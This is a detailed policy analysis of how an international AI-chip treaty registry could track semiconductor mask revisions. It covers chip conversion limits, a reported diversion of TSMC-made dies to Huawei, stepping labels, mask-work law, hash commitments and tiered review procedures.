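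Suppose a model has 8 billion weights of eight bits each. The chip has to read all 8 gigabytes for every token it generates for a single user. At 4 terabytes per second, it could produce at most 500 tokens per second, and at 64 gigabytes per second, at most eight. Extra multipliers would not help, because they would be waiting for data. Phone chips usually have memory connections of similar speed to the slower one, and those of server processors are several times faster but still much slower than the H20's.

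New wiring cannot add a high-bandwidth memory interface to a chip that lacks one, because the interface needs thousands of closely spaced contacts with their own driver circuits. These take up a recognisable strip along the edge of the die.

Network chips are the exception, because their connections are fast enough that bandwidth alone would not rule out the conversion. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, a leading switch chip, moves 51.2 terabits (6.4 terabytes) per second, which is more than the H20 reads from memory. The rest of the system would look unusual, though, because each of the chip's links would have to lead to a device that could supply model weights at full speed.

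#### Power

Power rules out phone chips more clearly than large ones. The H100 draws up to 700 watts. If a converted chip used the same power per unit of TPP, plus the 60% penalty that Shah measured, the phone chip with a 1% reserve would need about 18 watts, more than a phone can shed as heat for long. The conversion would gain little anyway, because many phone chips already have a block for AI arithmetic. A block that does 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 320, more than the 250 that the reserve could add.

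On the large chip with a 1% reserve, the new circuits would need about 140 watts, which is manageable in a package designed for several hundred. With the 6.87% reserve, they would need nearly 1,000 watts. These estimates are probably somewhat too high for the arithmetic alone, since the H100's power figure includes its memory, but they leave out the extra power that long wires would use.

Together, these limits make a useful accelerator very unlikely on an ordinary chip with a scattered reserve of about 1%. Phone chips run into all of them. Large processors have enough transistors and power but lack the memory connection. Large network chips are the least certain case, because wiring is the main obstacle left and nobody has published an attempt. A regulator would want to know the filler shares of current chips before relying on this conclusion.

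### A base designed for later conversion

The reassuring results for ordinary chips assume that the designer did not plan the conversion. A treaty party could register a chip as a network processor and first wire it as one, but build the base layers to support an accelerator as well. If the area reserved for the accelerator were continuous, with enough memory and fast connections beside it, none of the four obstacles would apply. For example, a reserve covering 10% of an 800 mm² die could hold multipliers with a TPP of about 20,000, more than an H100's. Later, the registry would receive only a few new wiring masks for a product it had already approved.

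A large reserve does not prove bad intent. Shah recommends building some features from gate-array cells so that the maker can later swap them for others, and Petit and Challier suggest something similar for products that will need large changes. But idle silicon is expensive because the maker pays for it on every die it sells, and few would include circuits for high-bandwidth memory in a product that never uses it.

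To guard against this, a review has to cover what the base layers could become as well as what the first product does. Reviewers would estimate the highest TPP that any wiring of the base could support, and check its memory and outside connections. If the estimate were above the treaty's limit, they would treat the base as an accelerator from the start, whatever the maker called the product. They would then have already considered any later wiring change that could take the chip past the limit. A change to the base layers would need a new estimate.

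This would make registration much more intrusive, because the maker would have to disclose its base-layer layout. The simple formula gives a large ordinary chip a TPP of 2,000 from a 1% reserve, above the 1,600 at which US controls can begin, so a registry that relied on the formula alone would flag many harmless products. The registry would have to judge that figure together with the chip's memory connections and the layout of the reserve.

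Even then, reviewers could miss a base that combined a moderate reserve with other circuits that had an innocent purpose. But the party would have to design, test and manufacture two products on one base, and the accelerator would be worse than a purpose-built one.

### A false description at first tape-out

A party that wants secret accelerators has simpler options than swapping masks, such as ordering a complete accelerator under a false name or through another company. The fab will then print the whole design from its first mask set.

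Something similar seems to have happened at TSMC. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, one of China's main AI accelerators, and found a logic die made by TSMC. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since September 2020. TSMC informed the US government and halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-machine maker Bitmain, after finding that a chip Sophgo ordered matched the one in the Ascend. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Sophgo to its Entity List, which restricts what American and many foreign suppliers can sell to a company.

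According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Huawei obtained more than two million advanced dies through shell companies, and TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion. Public evidence doesn't establish what Sophgo knew or how many of the dies came through its orders.

IFP's other report puts the H200's processing power about 32% above that of the Ascend 910C, which has two dies of the 910B type. Each die would therefore have a TPP of about 6,000, and two million dies would equal roughly 750,000 H100s before packaging losses. To get the same total from ordinary large chips with a TPP of 2,000 each, a party would have to convert about six million of them, and would still face the wiring and memory problems described above.

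A registry that recorded only the customer's description would probably have missed this order, but the mask data would have given reviewers a chance to catch it. The Ascend die's base layers contained its compute blocks and its connections for high-bandwidth memory from the start, and both would look out of place in many other kinds of chip. A registry could also help after the fact. TSMC could connect the die in the Ascend with Sophgo's order because it had its own production records. An international body with similar records could trace a suspicious die to its mask set without relying on the fab to report the match.

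US rules now rely less on the customer's description. Since January 2025, they have presumed that certain advanced logic chips are upper-tier data-centre accelerators unless the fab or packaging company can show otherwise. One way to do this was to show that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrows the options for chips from designers that the US government has not approved or authorised, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. According to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026), a fab can no longer judge a design's performance from the customer's specifications, and TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers.

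The presumption also covers old 16- and 14-nanometre processes, and Morales reports that it threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. A treaty registry that presumed every large base was an accelerator would cause similar disruption unless it could clear ordinary chips quickly.

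## How do chip makers and legal registers tell versions apart today?

A fab keeps records of which masks it used for which customer, as TSMC did for Sophgo. Outside the fab, people rely on what the chip maker tells them. The maker names each revision, prints a code on the package and often builds a number into the circuit for software to read. If a change could affect customers, the maker usually sends them a notice. In the United States, the owner of a chip's layout can also register it with the Copyright Office, which has registered layouts since 1985.

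### Stepping labels

A stepping is a chip maker's label for one revision of a chip, usually a letter followed by a number. According to WikiChip's *Stepping*, the first silicon is usually A0, minor changes raise the number and larger ones advance the letter. Many makers apply this more strictly, so that a new number means only the metal layers changed and a new letter means the base layers changed too. An engineer would then expect a change from A0 to A1 to need a few new metal masks, and a change from A4 to B0 to need close to a full set.

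Raspberry Pi's RP2350, a small processor launched in August 2024, fits the stricter rule. Its A2 stepping let too much current leak through some of its input and output pins, and a hacking contest exposed security weaknesses. The A4 stepping corrects most of these faults. heise online's *Raspberry Pi has revised the RP2350 microcontroller* calls it a metal spin, and Raspberry Pi confirms in *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new hacking challenge* that it changes only the metal layers of the die. The company used an intermediate stepping, A3, to test some of the fixes. It did not offer A3 to customers who buy the bare chip, but planned to use about 30,000 A3 chips in its own Pico 2 boards.

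RP2350 chips with the A4 stepping are marked RP2350A0A4 or RP2350B0A4, according to CNX Software's *Raspberry Pi RP2350 A4 stepping fixes E9 GPIO Erratum, glitching bugs* (2025). The last two characters give the stepping. The letter after "2350" gives the package type, so a reader who took the B for a stepping would mistake a larger package for new base layers.

No standard requires makers to use steppings in this way. In one generation of its Core processors, Intel used separate steppings for dies with smaller caches, so a new label could mean a different product instead of a correction. If a fab replaces a mask because it is worn or to refine its blur correction, the chip maker normally has no reason to announce a new stepping.

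### Revision marks for each layer

A single label can't show which layers changed, so design teams often give each mask its own revision letter and draw it into the layer, in a corner of the die or in the strip between dies. An engineer can then read the revisions of the visible layers under a microscope.

By February 1986, the revisions of an experimental memory chip at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had become so hard to follow that an engineer wrote them down in *CrossRAM03 Revision Status* (Hoel, 1986). The chip had gone through revisions A, R, S and T within a few months, and two plants, ICL and VTI, were to make it. Hoel wanted to be sure that VTI would use the right revision of every layer.

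| Layer | Chip made at ICL | Chip planned at VTI |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor areas | A | T |
| n-type well | A | R |
| p-type well | A | R |
| n-type implant | R | T |
| p-type implant | R | T |
| Transistor gates | A | R |
| Contacts | A | T |
| First metal | A | A |
| Vias | S | S |
| Second metal | A | T |
| Protective coating | A | A |

The two chips shared only three masks, but much of the difference was unrelated to the circuit. VTI needed shapes drawn slightly larger or smaller than ICL did, and revision R partly adjusted for this. It also removed half-micrometre gaps that the mask maker could not print cleanly. Hoel notes that it contained no design changes. Revision S changed only the via layer, to fix an error in a circuit that drives one of the chip's outputs.

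Revision T removed an unwanted contact that had short-circuited part of the memory to the power supply, and corrected some wires that were too thin or too close together. It also adjusted more shapes for VTI and fixed a bug in the software that prepared the mask data. Only five of the VTI chip's 11 masks came from this revision, so "Revision T" would have been a poor name for the chip.

Xerox also generated revision R files for five layers, but these were identical to the revision A files, so a new letter on a layer doesn't prove that its pattern changed. An engineer can also edit a wire and forget to update the letter, which is just another shape in the drawing.

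An opaque package hides the characters etched into the die inside it (Nataraj, 2011, *Integrated circuit device with electronically accessible device identifier*). The code printed on the package may also be hidden, for instance if the chip is mounted face down.

### Revision numbers that software can read

Many chips can report their own revision. Most complex chips have a JTAG port, a small serial connection for testing and debugging, through which they can send a standard 32-bit identification code. Four bits give the version, 16 the part number and 11 the manufacturer, and the last bit is always 1. The version field can therefore distinguish only 16 versions. The industry standards body JEDEC assigns the manufacturer codes, but each manufacturer chooses its own part and version numbers. On PC processors, programs can also read the revision, called the stepping, with the CPUID instruction.

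Customers use a chip's revision number to decide whether their software still needs a workaround for an old fault, so the number has to change whenever the design does, even if only the metal layers are different. In the simplest arrangement, designers wire each bit to the power supply for a 1 or to ground for a 0, on whichever metal layer is convenient.

That can waste a mask, as Catalasan, Rakshani and colleagues (2012) explain in a Broadcom patent, *Memory cell for modification of revision identifier in an integrated circuit chip*. If a bug fix changes only the second metal layer but the revision bit is wired on the fourth, the maker needs two new masks instead of one, and the fourth-layer mask changes only the revision number. At Liu and colleagues' 5-nanometre prices, an extra mask of the ordinary kind would cost about $0.23 million. Catalasan and colleagues add that engineers could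 spend days rearranging the layout to avoid the extra mask.

One solution gives each bit of the revision number two conductors that run up through all the metal layers. One starts at the power supply and the other at ground, and the bit's value depends on which conductor reaches a fixed output point. To flip the bit, a designer crosses the two conductors on any one layer. Crossing them again, on that layer or another, flips it back. If a fix on the second metal layer raises the revision from 0 to 1, the designer adds one crossing on that layer. If a later fix on the fourth layer raises it from 1 to 2, which is 01 to 10 in binary, two bits have to flip, so the designer adds two crossings on the fourth layer, one for each bit.

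Nataraj's patent for NetLogic, a maker of network chips, uses broken connections to record the revision number. A signal path runs to ground through every layer that has a mask. When designers revise a layer, they leave out its link in the path, and the chip detects the break. With several paths, the pattern of breaks gives the revision number. Because the paths also pass through the base layers, designers who revise only a base layer can update the number without changing the wiring.

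Both methods make the number easier to update, but the designer still has to update it. Nataraj also mentions an alternative in which the maker writes the number into fuses or other one-time memory after fabrication, so it doesn't depend on the masks. Chips made from identical masks could then report different revisions, and chips made from different masks could report the same revision.

A family of small processors from STMicroelectronics shows how these numbers work in practice. STMicroelectronics' *STM32F405/407xx and STM32F415/417xx device errata* (2025), a list of the chips' known faults, gives eight revision codes on the package but only six numbers that software can read:

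| Code on the package | Number software reads | Last five bits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0x1000 | 00000 |
| Z | 0x1001 | 00001 |
| 1 | 0x1003 | 00011 |
| 2 | 0x1007 | 00111 |
| Y, 4 | 0x100F | 01111 |
| 5, 6 | 0x101F | 11111 |

Each new number sets one more bit to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. This would suit a design where each revision must change as little wiring as possible, but STMicroelectronics does not explain the pattern. The package codes follow no obvious order, and in two cases a pair of codes shares a number. In a related family, three codes share a number, according to STMicroelectronics' *STM32F427/437 and STM32F429/439 device errata* (2025). Some of these codes may stand for changes that don't affect software, such as a different assembly process, but the documents don't give the reasons.

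Revision A of the first family has a worse problem, because it reports the identity of an older product line, the STM32F2, and gives its revision as 0x2000 instead of 0x1000. STMicroelectronics advises programmers to check the processor core, which differs between the two lines. The company corrected the error in the next revision.

The fault list gives the same faults for all seven revisions after A, so a customer can't tell from it why any of the last six exist.

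### Product change notices and requalification

Customers who have designed a chip into their own products need warning before the maker replaces it with a new version. Under JEDEC's standard for these warnings, J-STD-046, suppliers should notify customers of changes that could affect a part's form, fit, function, quality or reliability. The notice normally goes out at least 90 days before the first changed parts ship, and a customer who doesn't respond within 30 days is considered to have accepted the change. A typical notice lists the affected part numbers, the change, the reason for it and the date.

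These criteria apply to the finished part, not its masks. A wiring change that fixes a bug would normally require a notice, while an identical replacement for a worn mask would not. For changes between these two, such as slightly widening a wire to improve yield, the supplier must judge whether the change could matter to customers. The supplier usually describes a revision in words without listing the masks it replaced.

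Chip makers also issue no notice for changes made before a chip goes on sale, because it has no customers yet. Nvidia changed Blackwell's mask at this stage, and the public learned of it from press reports and the company's financial results. Raspberry Pi's notice for the RP2350 covers the change from A2 to A4. The company used the 30,000 A3 chips in its own boards, so buyers of the bare chip didn't need to know about them, but a batch of that size would belong in a treaty registry.

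Carmakers want test results as well as a warning when a chip changes. AEC-Q100, a standard from the Automotive Electronics Council, sets the stress tests that a chip must pass before it goes into a vehicle. In one of them, the supplier runs 77 chips from each of three production lots at high temperature for 1,000 hours. If the supplier later changes the chip or the process in a way that could affect its form, fit, function, quality or reliability, it has to qualify the chip again.

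AEC-Q100 includes a table that matches types of change to tests, so the supplier doesn't have to repeat every test. The table has separate entries for changes to the transistors, rerouted circuits, die shrinks, new metal processes and a move to another fab. A metal-only bug fix would count as rerouting. The supplier proposes a test plan and shares the results with its customers, who decide whether the changed part is acceptable in their own vehicles.

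A registry could likewise scale its review to the type of change. However, the automotive tests are meant to find chips that might fail in use, so an undeclared accelerator could pass all of them.

### The US register of mask works

The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 created the closest legal precedent for a registry of mask sets. It protects "mask works", which are the patterns of a chip's layers, not the physical plates. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Federal Statutory Protection for Mask Works*, protection lasts ten years, but owners lose it if they don't register within two years of first selling the chip. The Office had processed more than 1,600 claims by June 1985, according to its *Annual Report*. China has run a similar register since 2001, with the same ten-year term and two-year deadline.

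The U.S. Copyright Office sets out the current American rules in *Registration of claims of protection in mask works*. Each version of a mask work generally gets one registration. The owner has to file the work in its most complete form, meaning the stage of manufacture closest to a finished chip. Owners can't correct a completed record unless the Office made the error. They can file a separate document that explains the mistake, but the courts decide its legal effect.

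Under these rules, registration of a chip already on sale covers the patterns it contained when it first went on sale, and the owner deposits four chips of that version. If Raspberry Pi had registered the RP2350, for example, the Office would hold four chips of the A2 stepping.

#### How the gate-array rule changed

Gate arrays, whose base layers can serve many products, soon complicated the rule of one registration per version. The industry wanted to register the unfinished base by itself. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Mask Work Protection; Implementation of the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984* (1985) explains that the Office worried owners would divide each chip into many small claims. A court could award up to $250,000 for each mask work infringed, so an owner who registered six parts of one chip might claim $1.5 million for a single act of copying. Separate claims on small parts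 could also deter rivals from studying a chip and designing their own version, which the Act allows.

The Copyright Office's interim rules of January 1985 accepted an unfinished form only if it made up at least 20% of the final chip. The Office did not check applications against earlier designs, and it presumed that anything smaller was an unoriginal combination of common parts. After complaints that the threshold was arbitrary, the final rules of June 1985 no longer made it an absolute bar. Owners could register smaller contributions if they disclosed them in full, but they also had to file the most complete form that existed.

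The U.S. Copyright Office's *Mask Work Protection; Registration of Claims of Protection in Mask Works* (1989) describes how the registration of gate arrays depended on who owned the layers. When a firm licensed a gate array to another company that added the wiring, each could register its own part. A large computer maker that designed both the base and the wiring had only one registration once it had made a finished chip. It could have registered the base before adding any metal, but such firms found this too disruptive to production. They complained that their combined registrations would make it harder to prove that someone had copied only the base. No federal court had yet decided a case under the Act, and the Office doubted that the disadvantage was serious, but it proposed an exception anyway.

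The exception, which became final in February 1991 and is still in force, lets an owner register the whole uncustomised gate array and the custom metal layers separately, even if a finished chip exists. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Registration of Claims of Protection in Mask Works; Gate Arrays* (1991), Compaq asked for the same treatment for standard cells, but the Office refused. IBM asked whether a base that contained memory cells would qualify, and the Office said it would. IBM also asked whether the "book metal layer" belonged with the base or the custom layers. The Office thought it probably belonged with the custom layers but declined to settle the point in the rules.

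The separate registrations would suit a treaty registry, since a reviewer could examine a shared base once and then treat each set of wiring masks as a new entry that refers to it. But the registry would have to answer IBM's question. Metal-configurable cells usually need new contacts as well as new wiring, so if the boundary were drawn just above the contacts, many ordinary repairs would count as changes to the base.

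#### Revised layouts

When a later version of a registered mask work is registered, the new registration covers only what is new in it. In an example from the 1985 interim rules, an owner registers nine layers and later a version with twelve. The second registration would cover any new elements in the first nine layers and any original material in the other three. The Copyright Office would refuse to register a version with only trivial variations.

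A bug fix that reroutes a few wires would probably count as trivial. The chip's owner would also have little reason to register it, because the earlier registration still protects almost all of the layout. Most metal-only changes therefore do not appear in the register, even when they fix errors in what the chip computes.

The Office also considered making applicants specify which parts of a layout were old and which were new. Most commenters thought this impractical, and some feared it would become a "trap for the unwary". The Office settled for a general description of the new contribution and encouraged applicants to name the earlier work. The objection that this is impractical is weaker today because software can compare two layouts layer by layer, as Shah did with his 12,000-gate block.

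#### What the owner can withhold

The owner of a product already on sale has to deposit four chips and a picture of every layer, magnified at least 20 times. WIPO's *Integrated Circuits (Mask Works), Regulations, 37 CFR Parts 150, 211*, an older text of the rules, allows the pictures to be drawings, plastic overlays or photographs. The chips may be defective if someone could still recover the layout by taking them apart.

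The pictures were useful in 1985, but they could not show a modern chip properly. The finest wires on a 5-nanometre process are about 15 nanometres wide, or 300 nanometres after magnification, still far too small to see. A picture of a large accelerator die that showed these wires a tenth of a millimetre wide would be nearly 190 metres across.

Owners can also keep some layers secret. For a product on sale, they can withhold up to two layers in every five and deposit "identifying portions" instead. These can be a printout of the layer's design data on microform, or a picture of the layer with less than half blocked out. If the product isn't on sale yet, they can withhold any layer if they supply identifying portions and one photograph of the visible layers. The public can inspect the Office's records, so these exemptions are the main protection for trade secrets.

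The same exemptions would be a serious weakness under a treaty. A chip maker could withhold 20 layers of a 50-layer chip, more than enough to hide every wiring mask that a conversion would change. A registry that needed all the layers would have to find another way to protect them.

### Who checks the record

The Copyright Office examines the form and the deposit but does not visit fabs or compare later chips with the registered ones. This limited check can work because an owner who files the wrong pattern mostly harms itself. The certificate counts as evidence of the facts stated in it, but a rival accused of copying has a strong reason to challenge those facts in court.

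A treaty would reverse the incentives. A party that wanted to hide an accelerator would gain from filing the wrong pattern, and no court case would expose the error. Chip makers have better reasons to be accurate with customers, who may return parts that don't perform as labelled. But a buyer of secret accelerators would not object to a package labelled as a network chip.

Hoel's list of layers is closer to what a treaty inspector would need, because it matched the masks to a particular production run. Xerox wanted VTI to make the right chip, so it had good reason to make the list accurate. An inspector could not assume the same of a party with something to hide and would have to check the list against the masks in the fab.

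## How could a treaty registry track revisions?

A treaty registry would need a list like Hoel's for every chip it covered, a way to check the list, and rules for deciding which changes deserve attention.

Published proposals cover parts of such a registry. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a scheme in which states would give an international organisation the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and update them regularly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes logging transfers of such chips between producers, sellers and resellers. Scher adds that experts could work out a chip's performance from its design, or by taking a finished chip apart, to check that new chips don't break limits on hardware research.

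Nobody seems to have published a way to track mask revisions. The record, worked example and review levels below are original, untested suggestions that draw on existing nuclear rules and cryptographic methods.

### What the record would contain

The registry could keep separate, linked entries for the mask data, the physical masks and the chips, because a list of masks filed under a product name stops working when two products share masks.

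| Entry | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Product family | The designer, the declared purpose and all products that share a base |
| Base set | The masks for every layer below the contacts, and the highest TPP that any wiring of them could support |
| Layer version | The pattern data for one mask: a version number, a fingerprint and the version it replaces |
| Build | The layer versions that together make one version of a chip, and the build it descends from |
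| Mask copy | One physical plate: its ID, the layer version it carries, its location and its status |
| Wafer lot | A batch of wafers: the mask copies the fab used, the stage reached and the products made |

The base set of masks ends below the contacts, the stage at which fabs already hold wafers, so that an ordinary repair does not change it. The registry would also record the maker's stepping label, but reviewers would not rely on it.

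### What a fingerprint can prove

A layer fingerprint is a hash, a short string that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size. With the common SHA-256 method, the 64-character hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. At a gigabyte per second, a computer could hash a terabyte of mask data in about 17 minutes.

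A chip's owner can therefore give the registry a file's fingerprint and keep the file itself. Harack and colleagues call this a commitment. If inspectors later ask for the file, they can hash it themselves, and a result that differs from the fingerprint shows that the owner has substituted another file. An owner can also commit to many pieces of data and reveal only the few that inspectors pick. Harack and colleagues suggest using several hash methods in parallel for extra assurance.

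The registry can confirm that two files are identical by comparing their fingerprints, but a mismatch could come from a change to the whole layer, one wire or just the date that the software wrote at the top of the file. To avoid false alarms, the registry would need a standard file format that lists the shapes in a fixed order and leaves out dates and comments.

Fingerprints would be more useful if each mask had two, one for the layout as the designers drew it and one for the mask data after optical correction. A new correction would then change only the mask-data fingerprint.

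The owner could also divide each layer into small squares and hash them separately. An 800 mm² die contains 80,000 squares measuring 0.1 mm on each side, and their hashes would take up less than 3 megabytes per layer. If a repair changed 12 squares, inspectors would know where to look and, without having seen any of the layer, that more than 99.9% of it was the same.

However, small squares are easier to guess. Chips contain many repeated patterns, so a rival could hash a likely pattern and look for a match. The owner can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each square before hashing it. Each square must keep its number in later versions, or its hash would change even if its pattern had not.

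### Comparing the shapes

Inspectors need a geometric comparison to measure a change. Layout software overlays the old and new versions of a layer and keeps only the areas that one version covers and the other does not. If designers add 200 nanometres to the length of a wire 40 nanometres wide, the software finds a patch of 40 × 200 = 8,000 square nanometres. If they move a wire of the same width that is 1,000 nanometres long, the software finds one patch at the old position and another at the new one, totalling 2 × 40 × 1,000 = 80,000 square nanometres.

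The area of a change is a poor guide to its importance. One new via might switch on a block of multipliers that the first version left unconnected, while a change to thousands of power wires might not affect the chip's function. Area helps to sort revisions, but the TPP estimate for the base set protects against a small, important change because it already covers every possible wiring.

Optical corrections need a different test because they move edges all over a layer. Software can simulate the pattern the new mask would print and check that it matches the drawn layout to within a few nanometres. The simulation depends on a confidential model of the fab's process, so the fab would probably have to run it under supervision.

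### Who should make the comparison

| Who compares | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | They can follow up anything odd | They would see valuable designs, and perhaps the weights of an AI model |
| A trusted third party | Inspectors do not need to see the layouts | Both sides must trust it, and it would hold many firms' secrets in one place |
| The owner, under supervision | The data stay with the owner | The owner controls the building and might tamper with the computer |

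An independent mask shop already has the data and could act as a third party, but it works for the chip makers it would be checking.

Supervision by inspectors looks best for routine comparisons. Inspectors could choose a computer at random from a sealed stock, and both sides could examine the comparison software beforehand. The owner would load the old and new layers, and the computer would check their fingerprints against the registry. It would then report only the kinds of results both sides had agreed on, such as the number of changed shapes and their total area. Afterwards, both sides would watch the owner destroy the computer's storage.

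Confidential computing might eventually make the visit unnecessary. It uses hardware protections to run agreed code on data that the computer's operator cannot read. Harack and colleagues warn that a state with strong hacking skills might find flaws in it, and that Nvidia's version for its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

The owner also needs protection from the inspectors. Discussing electricity data, Harack and colleagues point out that a verifier could design its questions to learn more than it should. Inspectors who could compare a chip with any layout could also learn too much, by trial and error. The software should therefore accept only registered versions from one product family.

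If the result looks odd, inspectors would need to see the affected part of the layout, which they could do on the owner's premises. The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly lets officials review AI training code and data at the training facility, but inspectors may not take data or storage devices away.

### One chip through five events

A hypothetical network chip, the N1, has 70 masks. Masks 1 to 30 form the base set, and masks 31 to 70 make the contacts and wiring. The table shows the chip's registry entry after each event. The fingerprint column counts only mask-data fingerprints.

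| Event | Build and parent | Layer versions in the build | Fingerprints on file | Plates made so far | Wafer lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tape-out | Build 1, no parent, labelled N1 A0 | Version 1 of all 70 masks | 70 | 70 | Lot 1: 5 wafers finished, 20 held |
| Four-mask metal fix | Build 2, from build 1, labelled N1 A1 | Version 2 of masks 41–44, version 1 of the rest | 74 | 74 | Lot 1: the 20 held wafers finished as build 2 |
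| Damaged mask 12 remade from the same data | Still build 2 | No change | 74 | 75, one destroyed | Lot 2: 25 wafers held |
| Optical correction to mask 20 | Build 3, from build 2, still labelled N1 A1 | As build 2, with version 2 of mask 20 | 75 | 76, one destroyed | Lot 3: 25 wafers held, made with the new mask 20 |
| Metal-only derivative, the N2 | Build 4, from build 3, labelled N2 A0 | As build 3, with new versions of masks 41–58 | 93 | 94, one destroyed | Lot 3: 15 wafers finished as build 3, 10 as build 4 |

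At the first tape-out, reviewers examine the base set and estimate its highest possible TPP. That estimate still applies after all four later events because none of them changes the base's drawn layout.

The metal fix adds four fingerprints, but the four old plates still exist and the fab could use them again. The replacement for mask 12 adds a plate but no new fingerprint, because its data match an existing version. If the fab had quietly altered the pattern, the data would not match and the registry would need a new layer version.

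The optical correction creates a new build, although the maker has no reason to change the label. The layout fingerprint of mask 20 stays the same, but its mask-data fingerprint changes.

The N2 shares 52 masks with the build it came from and differs in 18. It differs from the first N1 in 19, because mask 20 changed in an earlier revision. A reviewer who compared the N2 only with the build it came from would miss that change.

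#### Why the registry should approve builds

By the end, the fab has plates for two versions of mask 20, three versions each of masks 41 to 44, and two versions each of masks 45 to 58. It could combine them in 2 × 3⁴ × 2¹⁴ ways, or about 2.7 million. Most of these chips would not work, and only four combinations are on record. If the registry approved masks one by one, the fab could make chips that no reviewer had considered, so the registry should approve complete builds.

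Even an honest fab could make an unlisted combination of masks. Lot 2 contains wafers made with the old mask 20. If the fab finishes them with the N2's wiring masks, they will match neither build 3 nor build 4. The fab would have to report the mask versions it used for each lot, and the registry could then add a harmless combination automatically.

Old masks should stay in the registry until someone verifies that they have been destroyed. The 2025 draft applies this rule to AI chips, counting broken and surplus ones as working until its technical body certifies that the owner has destroyed them.

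### What nuclear plants must report

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem since the 1970s, because a change to a plant can make the existing inspection plan inadequate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its model agreement, available from the Federation of American Scientists, requires states to describe each plant's purpose, capacity, layout and flow of material. For modifications relevant to safeguards, the state must supply new design information "sufficiently in advance" for the agency to adjust its procedures. The agency can send inspectors to verify the information, and re-examines it when operating conditions change or its own methods improve.

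The model agreement does not give a number of days, but national rules do. The American regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, covers plants the government has identified under its agreement with the IAEA. The UK government's draft *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) would tighten the British rules.

| | American regulation | Draft British regulations |
|---|---|---|
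| Changes that need advance notice | Types listed in the plant's licence or certificate | Changes to its purpose or type, category of nuclear material, capacity or maximum inventory |
| Notice | At least 180 days before work starts | Preliminary design once the operator decides, final design at least 200 days before work starts |
| Other changes | With the first inventory change report after completion | Within 15 days, instead of the current 30 |

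The British draft sorts changes by their effect on what the plant is and can do, not by how much equipment the operator replaces. That approach suits masks too, since a full respin for a shrink may matter less than a change to two wiring masks that enables an accelerator.

The model agreement has lighter requirements for routine events. States report changes in their stock of nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month, and can combine small amounts, such as laboratory samples, into one entry. They must report without delay if they may have lost material, or if a barrier has unexpectedly changed so that someone could remove material.

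*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. The serious failures involved undeclared plants. A mask registry would also miss undeclared fabs, although Koopmanschap and Barten argue that fabs capable of making frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex to hide.

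### Four levels of review

A registry could apply the same principle to masks, with four levels of review.

| Level | Trigger | What reviewers do | When the fab may proceed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | A new plate from registered data | Record it and check a few plates | At once, with a monthly report | Remade mask 12 |
| Automatic comparison | An optical correction, or a small wiring change for the same product | Run the agreed software under supervision | It can make wafers at once, but ship chips only after the comparison | Four-mask fix, new mask 20 |
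| Wiring review | A larger wiring change, or a new product on an examined base | Check the new function, TPP and memory connections | It can make wafers at once, but ship chips only after the review | The N2 |
| Full examination | A new base set, or a change to the drawn layout of an old one | Estimate the highest TPP that any wiring could support | Only after approval | First tape-out |

The line between small and larger wiring changes could start at 2% of the wiring area on any layer. That figure is a placeholder, and regulators would need chip makers to share data on past repairs before they could set a sensible one.

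If a chip's base already counts as an accelerator, new wiring cannot turn the chip into an undeclared one, so most revisions of such chips would need only the automatic comparison. Nvidia's yield fix for Blackwell would probably have needed only that comparison. A treaty that also restricted improvements in chip performance would need a further check for revisions that make an accelerator faster.

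On-chip governance circuits would need stricter treatment. If a treaty required every accelerator to contain a circuit that reported the chip's location, cutting one wire might disable the circuit. The owner could register the squares that contain the circuit and its connections. Any change to those squares, however small, would then change their hashes and trigger a wiring review.

#### When almost every chip needs a respin

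Nearly every new chip goes through at least one respin, so a registry that examined each revision in full would soon have a backlog. In an invented example, the 500 chip designs covered by a registry might produce 5,000 replacement plates, 1,000 optical corrections, 500 wiring changes, and 100 new or altered base sets in a year. With numbers like these, the registry would need to sort revisions by type to decide which to examine in full.

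If experts spent eight person-weeks on each of the 6,600 filings, the registry would need about 1,200 reviewers working 45 weeks a year. If software cleared nine in ten of the corrections and wiring changes, the other 150 took two person-weeks each, and the 100 base sets took eight each, the total would fall to 1,100 person-weeks, or about 24 reviewers. The registry would also need staff to supervise the comparisons and check plates.

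A treaty could begin with accelerators and add other large chips later. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and inspectors at first checked only research reactors and later all of a state's nuclear plants.

#### When an owner splits a large change into small ones

An owner could avoid a wiring review by keeping each revision below the threshold. If the limit were 2% and five revisions each changed a different 1.5% of a layer, each would pass when compared with the version before it, but together they would change 7.5% of the layer.

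The software should therefore compare each new build with its parent and also with the last build that experts reviewed. In this example, the second revision would bring the total to 3% and trigger a wiring review. Comparing the layouts directly is better than adding up the size of every revision, because the sum would count both a change and its reversal even though the layout ends up the same.

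Optical corrections could drift in the same way. If each correction moved an edge by 2 nanometres and the software compared each mask only with the previous one, ten corrections could move the edge by 20 nanometres. Comparing the printed pattern with the drawn layout each time prevents this.

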